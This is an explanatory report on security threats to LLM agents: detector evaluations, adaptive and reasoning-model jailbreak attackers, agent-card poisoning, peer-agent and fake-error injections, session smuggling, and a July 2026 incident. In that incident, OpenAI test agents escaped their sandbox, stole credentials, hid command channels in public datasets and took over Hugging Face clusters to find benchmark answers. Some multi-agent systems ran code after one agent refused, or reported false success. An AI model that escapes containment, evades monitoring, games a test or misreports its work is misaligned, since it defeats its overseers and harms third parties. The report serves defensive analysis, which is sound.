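PIGuard was the hardest of the seven defences to beat on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. An agent that does nothing cannot be hijacked, so a low attack success rate means little without a measure of how well the agent can still do ordinary tasks.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found that most published evaluations use a fixed attack strategy and that most leave out the false positive rate. Chu gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but is impractical because it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. The survey doesn't quantify either finding, and one person classified all the papers, but the other studies here don't contradict the general picture.

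Where researchers have measured false-positive rates, the rates are often high. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that prompt-injection detectors at their default settings flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs from an agent's tools. At that rate, a task that needs five tool outputs has a 67% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.8^5), assuming errors are independent. When the researchers raised the thresholds so that the detectors flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, the detectors missed almost every injection.

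PIGuard did badly on AgentDojo even though no attacker had adapted to it. On BIPIA, an older collection of test injections, it caught nearly every injection at the same 1% false positive rate. BIPIA's documents differ from the structured text that software tools produce, and a detector can do well on one and badly on the other. Detectors built for agents caught most AgentDojo injections but missed most of those in BIPIA.

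*PromptSleuth* (2025) found that, on a test set of medium difficulty, all the template-based defences flagged every harmless prompt yet missed between 88% and 99% of the attacks. Reversing their verdicts would have classified every harmless prompt and most attacks correctly, so the results may be partly due to the test set.

A few developers publish both kinds of error rate. *PromptArmor* (2025), which introduces a detector for injected instructions, reports how often the detector flags clean data and how often it misses contaminated data. These figures make the defence easier to judge, but it can still be broken. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a multi-stage attack on the Slack portion of AgentDojo. Against PromptArmor, the first stage succeeded 8% of the time, and later stages brought the total to 75.5%. The same attack reached only 30% against a sanitizer, a component that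 cleans up tool outputs before the agent reads them. The agent was about equally useful with either defence, so defences that affect usefulness similarly can differ greatly in robustness.

Stacking several filters probably helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. In that case, two filters that each let through 10% of injections would together let through only 1%. But PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are similar models trained on similar data, so they probably miss many of the same inputs. Each filter also adds false alarms. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past combinations of filters too, though they give no separate success rate for combinations. They still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

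Layering different kinds of defence is more promising. For prompt injection, Chu recommends separating instructions from data with StruQ, filtering what tools return, running the tools in a sandbox and asking a person to confirm any action that can't be undone. StruQ failed every time in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Those tests didn't cover the sandbox or the confirmation step, which can work even when nobody has recognised the injection.

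### A language model as the attacker, over 15 rounds

Attacks that use search or reinforcement learning need someone to build and run a system for them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested a simpler setup, in which one off-the-shelf language model attacks another and reads its replies. They wrote 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. In another, the defender is a coding assistant whose input includes an earlier user's password.

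Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Every pairing fought five battles per scenario, 945 in total, and each battle ran for up to 15 rounds. The attacker kept a record of its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scores, while the defender began each round with no memory of the earlier ones.

Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% to 1% of battles, depending on the defending model. Over all 15 rounds, they succeeded in 8.3% to 19.0% of battles, according to the abstract Jain and colleagues published for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. The range is 7.9% to 16.8% in their full paper, which includes experiments from July 2026. The success rate was still rising when the battles ended.

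An attacker with 15 attempts would win more often than one with a single attempt even if it learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. The attacker won 13 of 36 battles when it could see its history, and none of 36 when it had the same 15 attempts but couldn't see its history. With so few battles, the true win rate without the history could be nearly 10%, but most of the gain clearly came from learning.

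Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which probably makes the gap between round 1 and round 15 larger than it would be on random tasks. The models also only produced text and didn't operate real tools. However, a commercial model may refuse to write some attacks, which could make defenders look safer than they are. GPT-5.4 won about 5% of its battles as an attacker and Opus about 17%, so the choice of attacker can change how safe a defender looks.

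An average over many tasks can also hide a serious weakness. Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates as defenders, but in a larger follow-up, attackers extracted the password from Opus in 30 of 60 battles, compared with 6 of 60 for GPT-5.4 and 3 of 60 for Gemini. In the scenario about accepting a paper, forged claims of authority worked against Gemini in 26 of 60 battles, against GPT-5.4 in one and against Opus in none.

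Jain and colleagues reduced some of these weaknesses by adding a paragraph to the prompt that told the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. Across six scenarios, Opus's success rate as an attacker fell from 41% to 26%. Its wins fell from 13 of 45 to zero in the paper-acceptance scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. This result is better than any Nasr and colleagues found for prompting defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the attacker had at most 15 attempts, compared with 800 in their tests.

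Giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds of the conversation also helped. On three scenarios, it cut the attacker's win rate from 57% to 31%. A model that has just refused a request may be more likely to refuse the next version of it. An attacker can remove this advantage by opening a new session, unless the operator links the sessions.

None of these studies measured what happens when the operator bans attackers. A ban should help against jailbreaks, where the attacker is a user with an account. It does less against prompt injection, because the hidden instructions usually arrive in an email or web page from someone without an account. Where bans apply, a defence that only slows the attacker down becomes more valuable. Suppose every failed attempt carries a 5% risk of a permanent ban. An attacker who needs 13 attempts, the median for undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, has about a 54% chance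 of reaching the last one without being banned, compared with about 10% for an attacker who needs 46, the median with PIGuard.

An attacker can also avoid a ban by developing the attack on another system. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful battles unchanged. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against a different one. Practising elsewhere is therefore effective if the attacker uses the same model as the target. Otherwise, success depends heavily on which two models are involved. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while inputs that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

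### What the 97.14% jailbreak rate counts

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) report a much higher figure in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in Nature Communications. They used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in a hidden scratchpad before answering, to try to jailbreak nine other models through conversation. The overall success rate was 97.14%.

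The study used 70 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons. Each attacker pursued each request in a ten-turn conversation with each target. Three language models then graded every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 combinations of attacker and target produced a reply that scored 5. Of the 70 requests, 68 (97.14%) succeeded.

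The 97% figure counts a request as a success if any of the 36 combinations worked, so the chance that a typical jailbreak attempt works could be much lower. If each combination had a 10% chance on each request, independently of the others, about 98% of requests would still count as successes (1 − 0.9^36). The real combinations were neither equally effective nor independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

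Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to two of the 70 requests (2.86%), compared with 34% for o4-mini, 61% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes mistakenly tried to prevent the jailbreak. The targets date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

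Hagendorff and colleagues showed that the attackers mattered. When they put the harmful requests to the targets directly, the targets rarely gave harmful answers. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker on a subset of the requests, only four of 900 replies got the top score. They conclude that the attack requires reasoning ability, though Qwen3's failures show that reasoning ability isn't enough. The attackers also needed instructions from people that explained how to handle refusals and suggested ways to persuade the target. A bare order to jailbreak the target didn't seem to work.

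The graders are a possible source of error. Two of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets and so graded their own replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the attackers. The graders' average scores closely matched the researchers' on 100 hand-scored replies, but nobody checked whether all the harmful instructions would work, so a confident but wrong recipe could still have earned a 5.

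Hagendorff and colleagues also tried a simple defence, attaching a fixed reminder to every message the target received. The reminder instructed the target to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for something harmful or had pushed the conversation in that direction. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages produced a top-scoring reply. They didn't let the attacker learn about the reminder and work around it, and they didn't measure how often the reminder made the targets refuse harmless requests.

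## Agents that trust messages from other agents

The defences in the previous section examine what a user types or what an agent reads. An agent that works with other agents also receives requests and reports from them, and in experiments from 2025, models often acted on these with less caution. An attacker can exploit this by impersonating or hijacking an agent that the target trusts. An identity check can catch an impostor but not a hijacked agent, because the hijacked agent's messages do come from the agent the target trusts.

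### How agents find each other

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets AI agents find other agents and give them work. For example, an assistant planning a trip could use A2A to hand the hotel booking to an agent that another company runs. Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. More than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026).

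An agent that accepts work publishes an agent card, a short file at a standard location on its web domain. According to the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*, the card lists the agent's skills with example requests, the address to send work to and the kind of login the agent requires. An assistant with a task to delegate reads the card, decides whether the agent suits the job and sends it the task. The assistant follows the task's status until the agent finishes, fails or refuses. It can't see the other agent's model, tools or plan, so it relies heavily on the card.

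A2A has no official directory of agents. An assistant can check the standard location on a domain it already knows, search a catalogue, or use a list written by its developer. A2A also doesn't define what skill names mean, so developers must write their own routing rules or let a language model read the agents' cards and choose.

If a language model reads the cards, whoever writes a card can try to manipulate the model. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes a demonstration in which a host agent gives each task to the agent with the most suitable card. The attacker writes a card designed to make the host send every task to the attacker's agent, along with the user's sensitive data. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes malicious instructions inside the card. A model may follow these instructions if the host agent's software pastes the card into the model's prompt.

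An attacker can also copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that the assistant sends its tasks to the attacker. Digital signatures can prevent this. The publisher signs the card with a private key, a number that only the publisher has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if one character of the card has changed.

A2A doesn't require publishers to sign their cards, and it only recommends that clients check the signatures, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on both signing and checking, as AG2's *Card Signing* shows. A valid signature doesn't make the publisher trustworthy, because an attacker can sign a malicious card with their own key. Ghumare advises developers to check the signature, then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation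 that owns the key.

Without such a check, the recipient can't tell who sent a message from the name on it. Anyone can label traffic with the name of a popular AI agent, as the password thieves at the online marketplace did.

### The same command by three routes

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's response to a harmful command depends on where the command comes from. They built agents with 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, and tried to get each agent to install a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer.

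The researchers delivered the command by three routes. In the direct route, a user typed it. In the document route, they hid it in tiny white text in a document, which the agent read to answer an innocent user's question. In the peer route, the agent that read the document couldn't run commands itself, so it passed the command to a second agent that could.

The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious prompt and tried each up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked, which raises the headline rates. The last column below, calculated from their detailed results, gives the approximate share of the 108 combinations of model and prompt that worked.

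| Route | Vulnerable models | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 74% |
| Document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 81% |

Only Llama 4 refused all six versions of the command from a user. It also refused all six in a document, but ran the program for four of them when another agent sent the command. So only one model strictly fits the claim that models obey another agent after refusing a user. Several others fit it less strictly. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the program for one version from a user, one from a document and four from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran it for three versions from a user, none from a document and five from another agent. Sending the command through another agent made little difference for models that were already easy to fool. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, ran the program for all six versions from a user and five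 from another agent.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people. That may be right, but the wording also differed between routes. The user and document prompts surrounded the command with text meant to pressure the model, such as orders in capital letters to ignore everything it knew. In the peer route, the second agent received the bare command, and its own instructions described its job as completing operations for other agents. No user sent the bare command, so part of the difference may come from the cleaner wording. Either way, passing an attack through an intermediary can remove the signs that would have made the target suspicious.

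In the direct route, five models identified the command as malicious but ran it anyway. The agents had only a brief instruction to work "efficiently and securely", so a more carefully secured product might do better. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### A false error message

A false report can do as much damage as an order. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on systems in which several agents share the work. One agent reads files, another browses the web, and others write and run code. In most of these systems, an orchestrator decides which agent acts next.

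In the simplest attack, a user asks what is in a file. The file contains malicious code and a fake error message, which states that the file can only be viewed by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reports the error to the orchestrator, which treats it as a routine obstacle and tells the code-running agent to run the file. Running it gives the attacker control of the computer.

A confused deputy, a term used in computer security since the 1980s, is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. An agent that reads files becomes one when it repeats an outsider's instruction in a status report, because the instruction then appears to come from a trusted agent.

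Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using two OpenAI models and two Google models from 2024. They ran AutoGen with three methods of choosing the next agent, and CrewAI with only the OpenAI models. They tested each combination of system and model with two wordings of the user's request and three fake errors, running each pairing of wording and error ten times, for 60 runs per combination.

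In the main test, the user asked about a malicious web page. The paper reports average attack success rates of 45% to 64% across the five systems. Its results for individual models imply higher averages, from about 49% to 77%, mainly because the paper seems to have swapped AutoGen's average for web pages with its average for local files. Success rates for individual pairings of system and model ranged from 2%, for MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash, to 100%, for one AutoGen setup with GPT-4o mini.

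Systems built on GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user openly asked for it, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of runs when the attack came through a web page. The user's request was harmless in those runs, so a model that checked only for harmful requests had nothing to refuse.

Three prompt-injection templates from earlier research almost never worked on the same systems. Triedman and colleagues take this as evidence that they have found a new type of attack. But the templates were fixed, and tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that other prompt injections may still work when a fixed template fails. The fake error is itself a prompt injection in the broad sense of the term, worded to suit a team of agents.

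Some of the systems ran the code even after one of their agents objected. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself and added a warning not to run it. The code-running agent then ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. A refusal protects the system only if the other agents treat it as final, and these systems worked around it instead.

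### Extra requests in a legitimate conversation

In these experiments, the attacker controlled a document or a web page but none of the agents. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that a malicious agent can carry out once another agent has given it a task. The team calls this attack agent session smuggling.

A2A lets two agents exchange several messages about one task, for instance when the agent doing the work needs more details. In the demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and it passed the job to a research assistant run by another party. The malicious research assistant slipped in its own requests before delivering the news.

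In one version of the attack, the malicious agent asked harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, the malicious agent described extra steps as part of processing the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not requested. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

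Session smuggling is well suited to adaptive attacks because a malicious agent can choose each question based on the last answer, whereas a poisoned document is the same for every reader. Unit 42 attributes the problem to misplaced trust rather than a flaw in A2A, and expects it to affect any system whose agents remember their conversations. Two demonstrations show that it is possible, but they do not measure how often it would succeed. Unit 42 had not seen criminals use the attack.

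### A travel agent asks for a refund

A system of AI agents needs both authentication, which establishes who sent a message, and authorisation, which determines whether the sender may have what it asks for.

A customer cancels a £240 hotel booking. The travel company's AI agent sends a signed message asking a payments agent at another firm to refund the £240 to the card that paid. The payments agent checks the signature with the travel company's public key. If the check passes, somebody with the company's private key signed exactly this message.

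A message fails the check if it comes from an impostor without the key, or if someone changes it on the way, for example from £240 to £2,400. A copy of a genuine message would still pass, so each message also needs a unique number that the payments agent accepts only once.

Now suppose the hotel's cancellation email contains a hidden instruction to send £2,400 to a new account, and the travel agent follows it. The agent signs the payment request with its usual key. The signature is valid because the request does come from the travel agent, but it can't show why the agent made the request.

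A genuine, uncompromised sender can also ask for more data than it needs. The travel agent might request the customer's full payment history to confirm one amount. The payments agent would know who was asking but would still need a rule for deciding whether to share the history.

One solution is to limit authority to each task. When the customer cancels, the booking system issues a permission for one refund of up to £240, for booking 7731, to the original card, within the next hour. The payments firm's software compares each request with that permission:

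| Request | Valid signature? | Within the permission? |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor asks for £240 | No | The check never gets this far |
| The travel agent asks for £240 to the original card | Yes | Yes |
| The hijacked travel agent asks for £2,400 to a new account | Yes | No |
| The travel agent asks for the full payment history | Yes | No |

Many companies would find it easier to give an AI travel agent standing permission to refund any booking up to £500. If the agent handled 1,000 bookings a day, someone who hijacked it could take up to £500,000 a day. If the agent instead needed separate permission for each cancellation, and there were 20 cancellations of £240 a day, the hijacker could move at most £4,800 a day, and only back to the customers' own cards.

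This works only if the hijacked agent can't create permissions itself. In the example, ordinary booking software issues them after the customer cancels. If the travel agent could report a cancellation on the customer's behalf, a hijacker could make it cancel bookings to trigger refunds. The refunds would still go to the right customers, but some would arrive without a room.

Version 1.0 of A2A partly addresses this by letting an agent that lacks permission for a step pause the task and ask for it. The request can travel back through a chain of agents to a person. As Ghumare explains, the pause doesn't authorise anything, and an agent mustn't assume that permission for one step covers later messages in the same task. The login details for the step should go directly to the agent that needs them, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them. The companies involved still have to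 decide who can approve a refund and how much that approval covers.

### Which remedies would have stopped the experiments

Apart from a small test of restricted tools, these studies didn't try the remedies below, so the table is an inference from how each attack worked.

| Attack | Signed cards | Authenticated messages | Authority limited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied card with a changed address | Yes, if the client knows the right key | Only if the client checks who replies | Limits the damage |
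| Lupinacci and colleagues, peer route | No | No | Yes, if answering a question gives no right to install programs |
| Triedman and colleagues, malicious web page | No | No | Yes, if reading a page gives no right to run code |
| Unit 42, share purchase | No | No | Yes |
| Unit 42, leaked conversation | No | No | Only if the task gives no right to share it |

Authentication would not have stopped any of the attacks in the three studies, because each message came from the agent that appeared to have sent it. It also would not have stopped Lee and Tiwari's self-forwarding instructions, since every copy after the first came from a legitimate agent in the same system. Triedman and colleagues report that this attack led systems using GPT-4o to take harmful actions over 80% of the time.

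Signed cards would have helped in the Unit 42 demonstration only if the financial assistant had refused to work with publishers it didn't know. Even that protection can fail, because an agent that behaves well for months can turn malicious after a software update that leaves its card and signature unchanged. Authentication is still worth having, partly because a rule such as "only the travel agent may request refunds" is useless if anyone can claim to be the travel agent. It also leaves a reliable record of who asked for what, which helps investigators after an attack.

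The best evidence on limited authority comes from a follow-up test by Lupinacci and colleagues. They removed the agents' general command-line access and left them a tool for ping, a program that checks whether another computer responds. The attack through a peer agent failed on all three models they tested. The second agent extracted the network address it needed and ignored the malicious command that followed.

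That result is weaker than it looks, because only the model's refusal stopped the attack. The tool would have passed the extra command to the computer, as it did when the attack came from a user or a document. When the researchers replaced ping with a file-search program that can also run other programs, attacks from a peer agent again worked on all three models. A ping tool that accepted only a valid network address would have blocked the attack from any source. A permission rule therefore has to cover everything a tool can do, and software outside the model has to enforce it.

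For the attacks by Triedman and colleagues, the right limit depends on the user's request. The orchestrator could withhold the ability to run code when someone only wants to read a web page, but not when they want help with programming. Running the code in a sandbox protects the rest of the computer, but not the data inside the sandbox. In CrewAI, attacks designed to steal personal data succeeded in 23% to 65% of runs with a malicious file and 3% to 27% with a malicious web page. Developers could also track which text came from untrusted sources and stop it from triggering code.

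Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions. The request has to reach the user through a channel the model can't influence, such as a phone notification. A request to approve buying ten shares would probably have alerted a user who had only asked for news. The leak is harder to stop this way because it happened over many small answers, and few users would carefully review each one.

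Unit 42 also proposes that the client agent compare each message from the remote agent with the user's original request, and end the conversation if the subject changes. As with other detection rules, an adaptive attacker could evade this one by sending only messages that seem relevant. In a conversation about market news, for example, a sudden instruction to buy shares is easy to spot, but a question about which companies the user has invested in sounds relevant.

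Narrow authority also makes teams of agents less useful, since their value lies largely in trying another approach when the first one fails, and sometimes that approach needs a permission nobody foresaw. A company can define limits for refunds in advance because they are common and predictable. But for an open-ended job such as "sort out my trip", the agent would have to stop and ask more often, and users can tire of approval requests just as analysts tire of alerts.

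## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live systems that serve its users. They did this by exploiting the fact that Hugging Face had given some of its internal software far more permissions than it needed. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and went looking for the answers, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

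In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given vulnerable software and must turn a known weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran it on its own computers with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and an internal research model, which drove most of the intrusion. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could get software through a package proxy, a server that downloads it for them.

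Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI followed with a detailed technical report in August. Hugging Face describes a single agent, whereas OpenAI's records show many agents in separate test runs. Neither company is neutral, but their evidence matches. For example, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

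### Into the dataset service

The agents first reached the public internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, through a previously unknown flaw in the package proxy. Agents in several test runs then inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks. On 9 July they gained a base outside OpenAI's network by taking over a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login.

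On 10 July an agent found 14 user credentials, secret codes that work like passwords, in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It checked that the accounts could upload files and shared the credentials with other agents. This step used only secrets that were already exposed and did not exploit a flaw in Hugging Face's software.

Hugging Face runs a service in which programs called workers open uploaded datasets and return their first rows. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a file-disclosure flaw. The dataset referred to files on the worker, which returned their contents as if they were ordinary rows. The files held credentials for Hugging Face's systems. They also held source code that showed how the service handled incoming datasets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

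The second flaw was a template injection, in which a program executes text that it should treat as plain data, in this case a field in a dataset's settings. An agent first checked, without running a command, that the flaw was usable. At 16:07 UTC that Saturday, about eleven and a half hours after the first file disclosure, an agent, possibly the same one, ran the first command on a Hugging Face worker. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

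### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face manages its workers with Kubernetes, software that runs programs across groups of computers called clusters. A worker that reads datasets needs very few rights on its cluster, but the agents found that the workers could access credentials with much broader rights. One credential let the agents start highly privileged programs on 11 servers, and they set up these programs so that deleted copies would be replaced automatically. Another was a key to the company's private network, which the agents used to register their own devices 181 times, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

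The agents' biggest gain in access came from an internal connection service that used the same powerful credential for several clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's analysis of the Hugging Face report, traces this to a setup error that had given the service's account full administrator rights. It puts the theft at 22:43 UTC on Saturday, less than seven hours after the first command. OpenAI places this step shortly before midnight and describes the first use of the credential as read-only. Early on Sunday the agents created new privileged programs in two connected clusters, so by then they could change the clusters as well as read from them. By OpenAI's count, they went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

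The agents spent much of the remaining time collecting files. One was a private 731 MB file belonging to CyberGym, a related benchmark. To download it, an agent forged an access token with a signing key stolen from Hugging Face, so the token passed the signature check. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and read an internal database using a password they had found in the dataset service's settings.

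Hugging Face states that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym (summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with the models, datasets and software it publishes. Another post-mortem, compiled by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance with Hugging Face's input, reports that the agents accessed three partial datasets, all from CyberGym.

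The small loss is weak evidence that Hugging Face had contained the agents well. The agents held administrator rights on several clusters, and a criminal with the same access could have wiped the clusters or held them to ransom. The agents used their access mostly to look for test answers. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not "gone rogue" but had cheated at the job it was given.

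### Several routes to the same files

The agents changed their method whenever something blocked them. They first tried to make a worker fetch credentials from an internal service of the cloud provider. Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses stopped this, as the security vendor Elastic notes in its analysis. The agents then switched to files on the worker's disk, which the list did not cover.

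Another agent needed an indirect way to use a stolen credential. It got a public website-screenshot service to load a page that queried Hugging Face, then read the answer from the screenshot. The test environments were also short-lived. When one disappeared, the agents downloaded their tools again in the next, took a new identity and restored their communications. Most attempts failed.

The activity that Hugging Face took to be one persistent agent came partly from several agents building on each other's findings. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident independently, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but shared findings on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. The first production credentials from Hugging Face were on the board 26 minutes after the worker disclosed them. Agents in other test runs repeated the file-disclosure attack. A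 GPT-5.6 agent reproduced the template injection on a different worker, and another used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

These agents could adapt much faster than the Go attacker. The Go researchers had to retrain their attacker for hundreds of GPU-days to get past each patch, whereas these agents could read what had worked for another agent and try it within the hour. This sharing also limits what a defender gains by stopping one agent, because the next can keep using a stolen credential until the defender revokes it.

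The published accounts mostly describe agents working around blocked connections and missing permissions. They contain much less about agents studying Hugging Face's detectors and changing their behaviour to avoid alerts. The intrusion is therefore good evidence of how agents adapt to permission rules, but weaker evidence of how well they can evade detection when they try.

### Commands hidden in ordinary traffic

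Many attackers set up their own server to send commands to computers they have broken into, but defenders can find and block it. On Saturday evening, an agent instead installed a small program on the compromised workers. Every five seconds, the program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, ran any it found, and uploaded the results to the same dataset, so the agents never had to contact the workers directly.

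Dataset workers routinely read datasets, so the addresses they contacted would have looked normal. The agents also used public text-sharing sites, file-hosting services and more than a hundred disposable addresses on a service that records web requests. As noze points out, filters based on a site's reputation don't block any of these, because they all have legitimate users.

The agents compressed and scrambled most of what they sent. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators recovered the rest after working out the key.

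The attacker did not disguise the timing of the requests. A program that checks a file every five seconds makes 17,280 checks a day, and a worker has few legitimate reasons to request the same small file that often. A rule that counted repeated requests might have caught this, though a more careful attacker could check at irregular intervals and accept slower control of the workers.

Hugging Face's responders noticed other signs that the attacker was software. It repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and left encryption keys behind. Its searches included benchmark names. Elastic recommends using such signs to help interpret an alert, not to block activity automatically. A deliberate attacker could easily remove some of these signs, such as the benchmark names.

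### 17,600 actions in four and a half days

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The daily totals come from noze, and the hourly rates are calculated from them.

| Day | Actions | Per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 176 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox, setting up communications |
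| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Breaking in and spreading between clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data, keeping access, cleaning up |

Most of the 17,600 actions come from logs that Hugging Face retrieved from the hijacked application on Modal. They include commands the agents ran there and answers they submitted to their test, so not all of them reached Hugging Face's own systems. The true total is probably higher, because investigators could count only the actions they recovered.

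An analyst who spent five minutes on each action would need nearly 1,470 hours, or about 183 eight-hour days, to review them all. Human attackers also produce long logs, but they have to sleep, and they tend to give up on routes that keep failing. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders," as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

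### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI contacted it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a language model separates real warnings from daily noise in the company's security data. Several warnings together revealed the intrusion.

Each early probe was too weak to trigger an escalation by itself, according to SANS, a security training institute whose Rob T. Lee co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem. Combining weak signals can solve this problem. Suppose three kinds of warning each occur in one ordinary hour out of 100. If they are independent, all three will occur together in about one ordinary hour out of a million, or once in 114 years. A real system gets more false alarms than this because warnings are often related. For example, one faulty software update can set off several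 of them. A person or a language model still has to judge whether the combination makes sense, and a language model can do that across far more data than a person can read.

The software identified a wider attack but did not mark the alert as critical, so it didn't page the on-call team immediately. Hugging Face said the mistake delayed its response, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. According to noze's harsher reading of the technical report, several security tools produced signals, but nothing combined them during the attack. The two accounts are compatible if the signals were combined late. In both, the tools detected something and the severity rating was too low.

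The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that severe ones page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been slower. The agents obtained the credential that opened several clusters less than seven hours after their first command. If a warning had come early in that period, someone paged within minutes would have had time to act, but by Monday morning it was far too late to prevent the spread.

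The agents regained access after losing individual routes, until security staff closed the vulnerable dataset service and cut off the agents' access to the internal network. Cleanup was unusually hard because the agents had scattered benchmark code across the systems, and much of it looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of examining every piece.

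### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to find out what the attackers had done. The requests included large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic.

The filters couldn't always distinguish investigators from criminals by text alone, because an investigator who asks what a piece of malicious code does may send exactly the same text as a criminal who wants to get it working. A provider could verify security teams in advance and use looser filters for them, but a team that first applies for verification in the middle of an attack may lose hours.

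Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are free to download, so Hugging Face could run it on its own computers. Agents built on GLM-5.2 worked through the logs, decoded most of the scrambled material and reconstructed the sequence of events. They also listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

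The intrusion quickly started an argument about whether governments should restrict open models. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia cited the intrusion when announcing an alliance to promote open security tools. Nvidia argued that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his company had never called for a ban on open models, but that some models could help attackers more than defenders. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question.

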